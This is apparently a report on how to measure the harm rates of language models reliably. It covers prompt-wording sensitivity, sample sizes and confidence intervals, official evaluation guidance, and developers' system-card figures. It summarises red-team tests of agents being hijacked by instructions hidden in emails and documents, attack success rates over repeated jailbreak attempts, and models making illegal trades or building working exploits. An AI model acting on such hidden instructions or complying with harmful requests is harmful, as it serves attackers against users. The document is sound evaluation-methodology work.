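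The paper recommends larger test sets and asks researchers to run them in full instead of choosing their own subsets. Researchers should document details such as templates, compare attacks at equal effort, and report refusals of harmless requests alongside harmful output. They should use several judges, have people check about 100 outputs whenever they test a new method, and sample several answers per prompt at realistic settings.

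Most of these proposals reduce noise without showing how much results depend on wording. Ten thousand prompts with the same sentence structure would give a precise result, but only for that structure. Beyer and colleagues recognise this problem, describing existing prompts as short, repetitive and nearly all in English, and calling for more variety in length and grammatical style. The grammar experiment by Klerings and colleagues, published a year later, suggests that this call for variety may be one of their most important recommendations.

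They also give arguments against their own position. Small test sets make research faster and cheaper, and can still detect big effects. A carefully chosen set of 100 questions can closely approximate a model's score on a benchmark of more than 15,000. Other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measures. These arguments support using small test sets for research on new methods more than for safety claims about finished models. Fifty prompts are enough to show that a defence cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10%. But if none of the 50 produces harmful output, the upper bound on the harm rate is still 5.8%.

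### Is the effect on safety established?

Ulurmak and Kurban are more cautious about prompt sensitivity. Their survey relies mainly on accuracy tests, especially the formatting experiments by Sclar and colleagues. They describe the extension to safety as "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

That is a fair reading of the accuracy tests, but the experiments by Zhou, Klerings, Angell and their colleagues measured harmful output directly and found that wording changed it by more than chance can explain in the models they tested. Most of those models are small or older than the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the effect on the newest models is much less certain.

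The survey's caution is more justified for punctuation and layout. Formatting changes affected all four models that made illegal trades in the insider-trading scenario, but that is only one scenario. On Agent Security Bench, changing the spelling of tool names had no detectable effect.

The survey's practical advice holds either way. It asks researchers to publish the exact prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results. If two models change places under reasonable variations of the prompt, researchers should report that the ranking depends on the test procedure. For safety tests in particular, Ulurmak and Kurban want six things specified:

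- the behaviour that counts as harmful
- what an attacker can see and change
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the attempts stop
- how the judge treats refusals and partial answers
- how often the model refuses harmless requests
- the exact model version, system prompt, settings and tools

### What does official guidance ask for?

Ulurmak and Kurban found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. But the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the US, have agreed on advice for related tests, published in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

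The network advises testers to run each item several times, report standard errors or intervals, check automatic judges against human labels on a representative sample, and record the model version and prompt templates. It recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also advises testers who adjust their prompts during development to keep separate items for the final result, with 20% to 30% of the total as a starting point.

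This advice would improve most of the experiments on harmful output, but the document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of refusal and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also allows testers to rewrite a prompt if a model does badly because the prompt doesn't suit it, since the aim is to find out what the model can do. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, whose maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from its developer. The equivalent for harm would be to look for the wording with the highest harm rate and then measure its harm rate on new requests.

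In January 2026, NIST invited comments on AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

According to the network, an appendix on safety and security in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. A harm rate that holds for only one phrasing would fall short of that, so a developer could reasonably use a test of several wordings as part of its evidence.

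CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives an example of a worst-case claim about a stated set of attacks. CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. It used one set of cases to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, task and channel. It then measured that attack's success rate on a separate set of cases, which avoids the bias from picking the worst result. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. That result covers only those attacks, so a new one could still succeed.

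The same report's results on cyberattack requests are less precise because it used only 30. If a model complied with three of them, the 95% interval for its compliance rate would run from about 2% to 27%. A test of that size can separate a model that refuses most requests from one that refuses few, but it can't rank two models that both refuse nearly everything. The results also depended heavily on how the task was presented. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software with no openly malicious purpose. The two sets of tasks differ in more than wording, but the gap shows that a refusal rate on one kind of prompt may reveal little about another.

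### What do developers report?

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29 points) in English-only tests on requests that violated its policies. The rate was 98.45% (± 0.46) without extended reasoning and 99.06% (± 0.36) with it.

If these margins are 95% intervals, they match the usual formula for a proportion with about 2,800 independent answers in each mode. If the test included many answers to the same request or closely related ones, the margins are too narrow for a claim about requests in general, though they could still be correct for the tested prompts.

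An overall rate can also hide a weak area. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the 1.4-point difference came from requests about illegal drugs, on which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time. Results differed little across seven languages, which is some evidence of stability under translation.

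In a July 2026 card, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in its website's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface with no system prompt. In a September card, it reported that such instructions also helped Mythos 5.1. A harm rate therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and another company that uses the same model with a different system prompt may get a different rate.

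Some tests measure how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rate with 100 is much lower, probably because some tasks are far harder to attack than others. A persistent attacker's success rate therefore can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate by assuming that attempts are independent. VentureBeat contrasts these figures with the jailbreak resistance reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, and considers both approaches valid but incomplete.

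Figures for many attempts are still uncommon. Ulurmak and Kurban collected public evidence on ten leading models and found direct single-attempt figures for seven, but 100-attempt figures for only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

### A result stated in full

Suppose a company announces that its model "refuses 98% of requests for help with fraud". Readers can't tell which of the four claims this is, or whether the other 2% of answers were harmful. A fuller statement, with invented numbers, might read:

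> We tested version 2.1 of the model in September 2026 with its public system prompt and a temperature of 1. We picked 400 requests for help with fraud at random from 6,000 that users had sent in English. A second model wrote 50 paraphrases of each request, two people removed those that changed the meaning, and we picked five of the rest at random. We collected five answers to each paraphrase, 10,000 in total. An automatic judge flagged 230 answers as giving usable help. Two people who did not know which paraphrase had produced each answer read all 230 and confirmed 180. They also read 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the judge had not flagged and found two harmful ones, which suggests that the judge missed about 20 in total. We estimate a harm rate of 2.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 2.8%. The interval allows for our choice of requests and paraphrases, for chance in the answers and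 for the judge's mistakes. For 36 of the 400 requests (9%), the two readers confirmed at least one harmful answer among the 25. These results apply to similar requests and paraphrases in English, but not to other languages, longer conversations or people who search for a wording that works.
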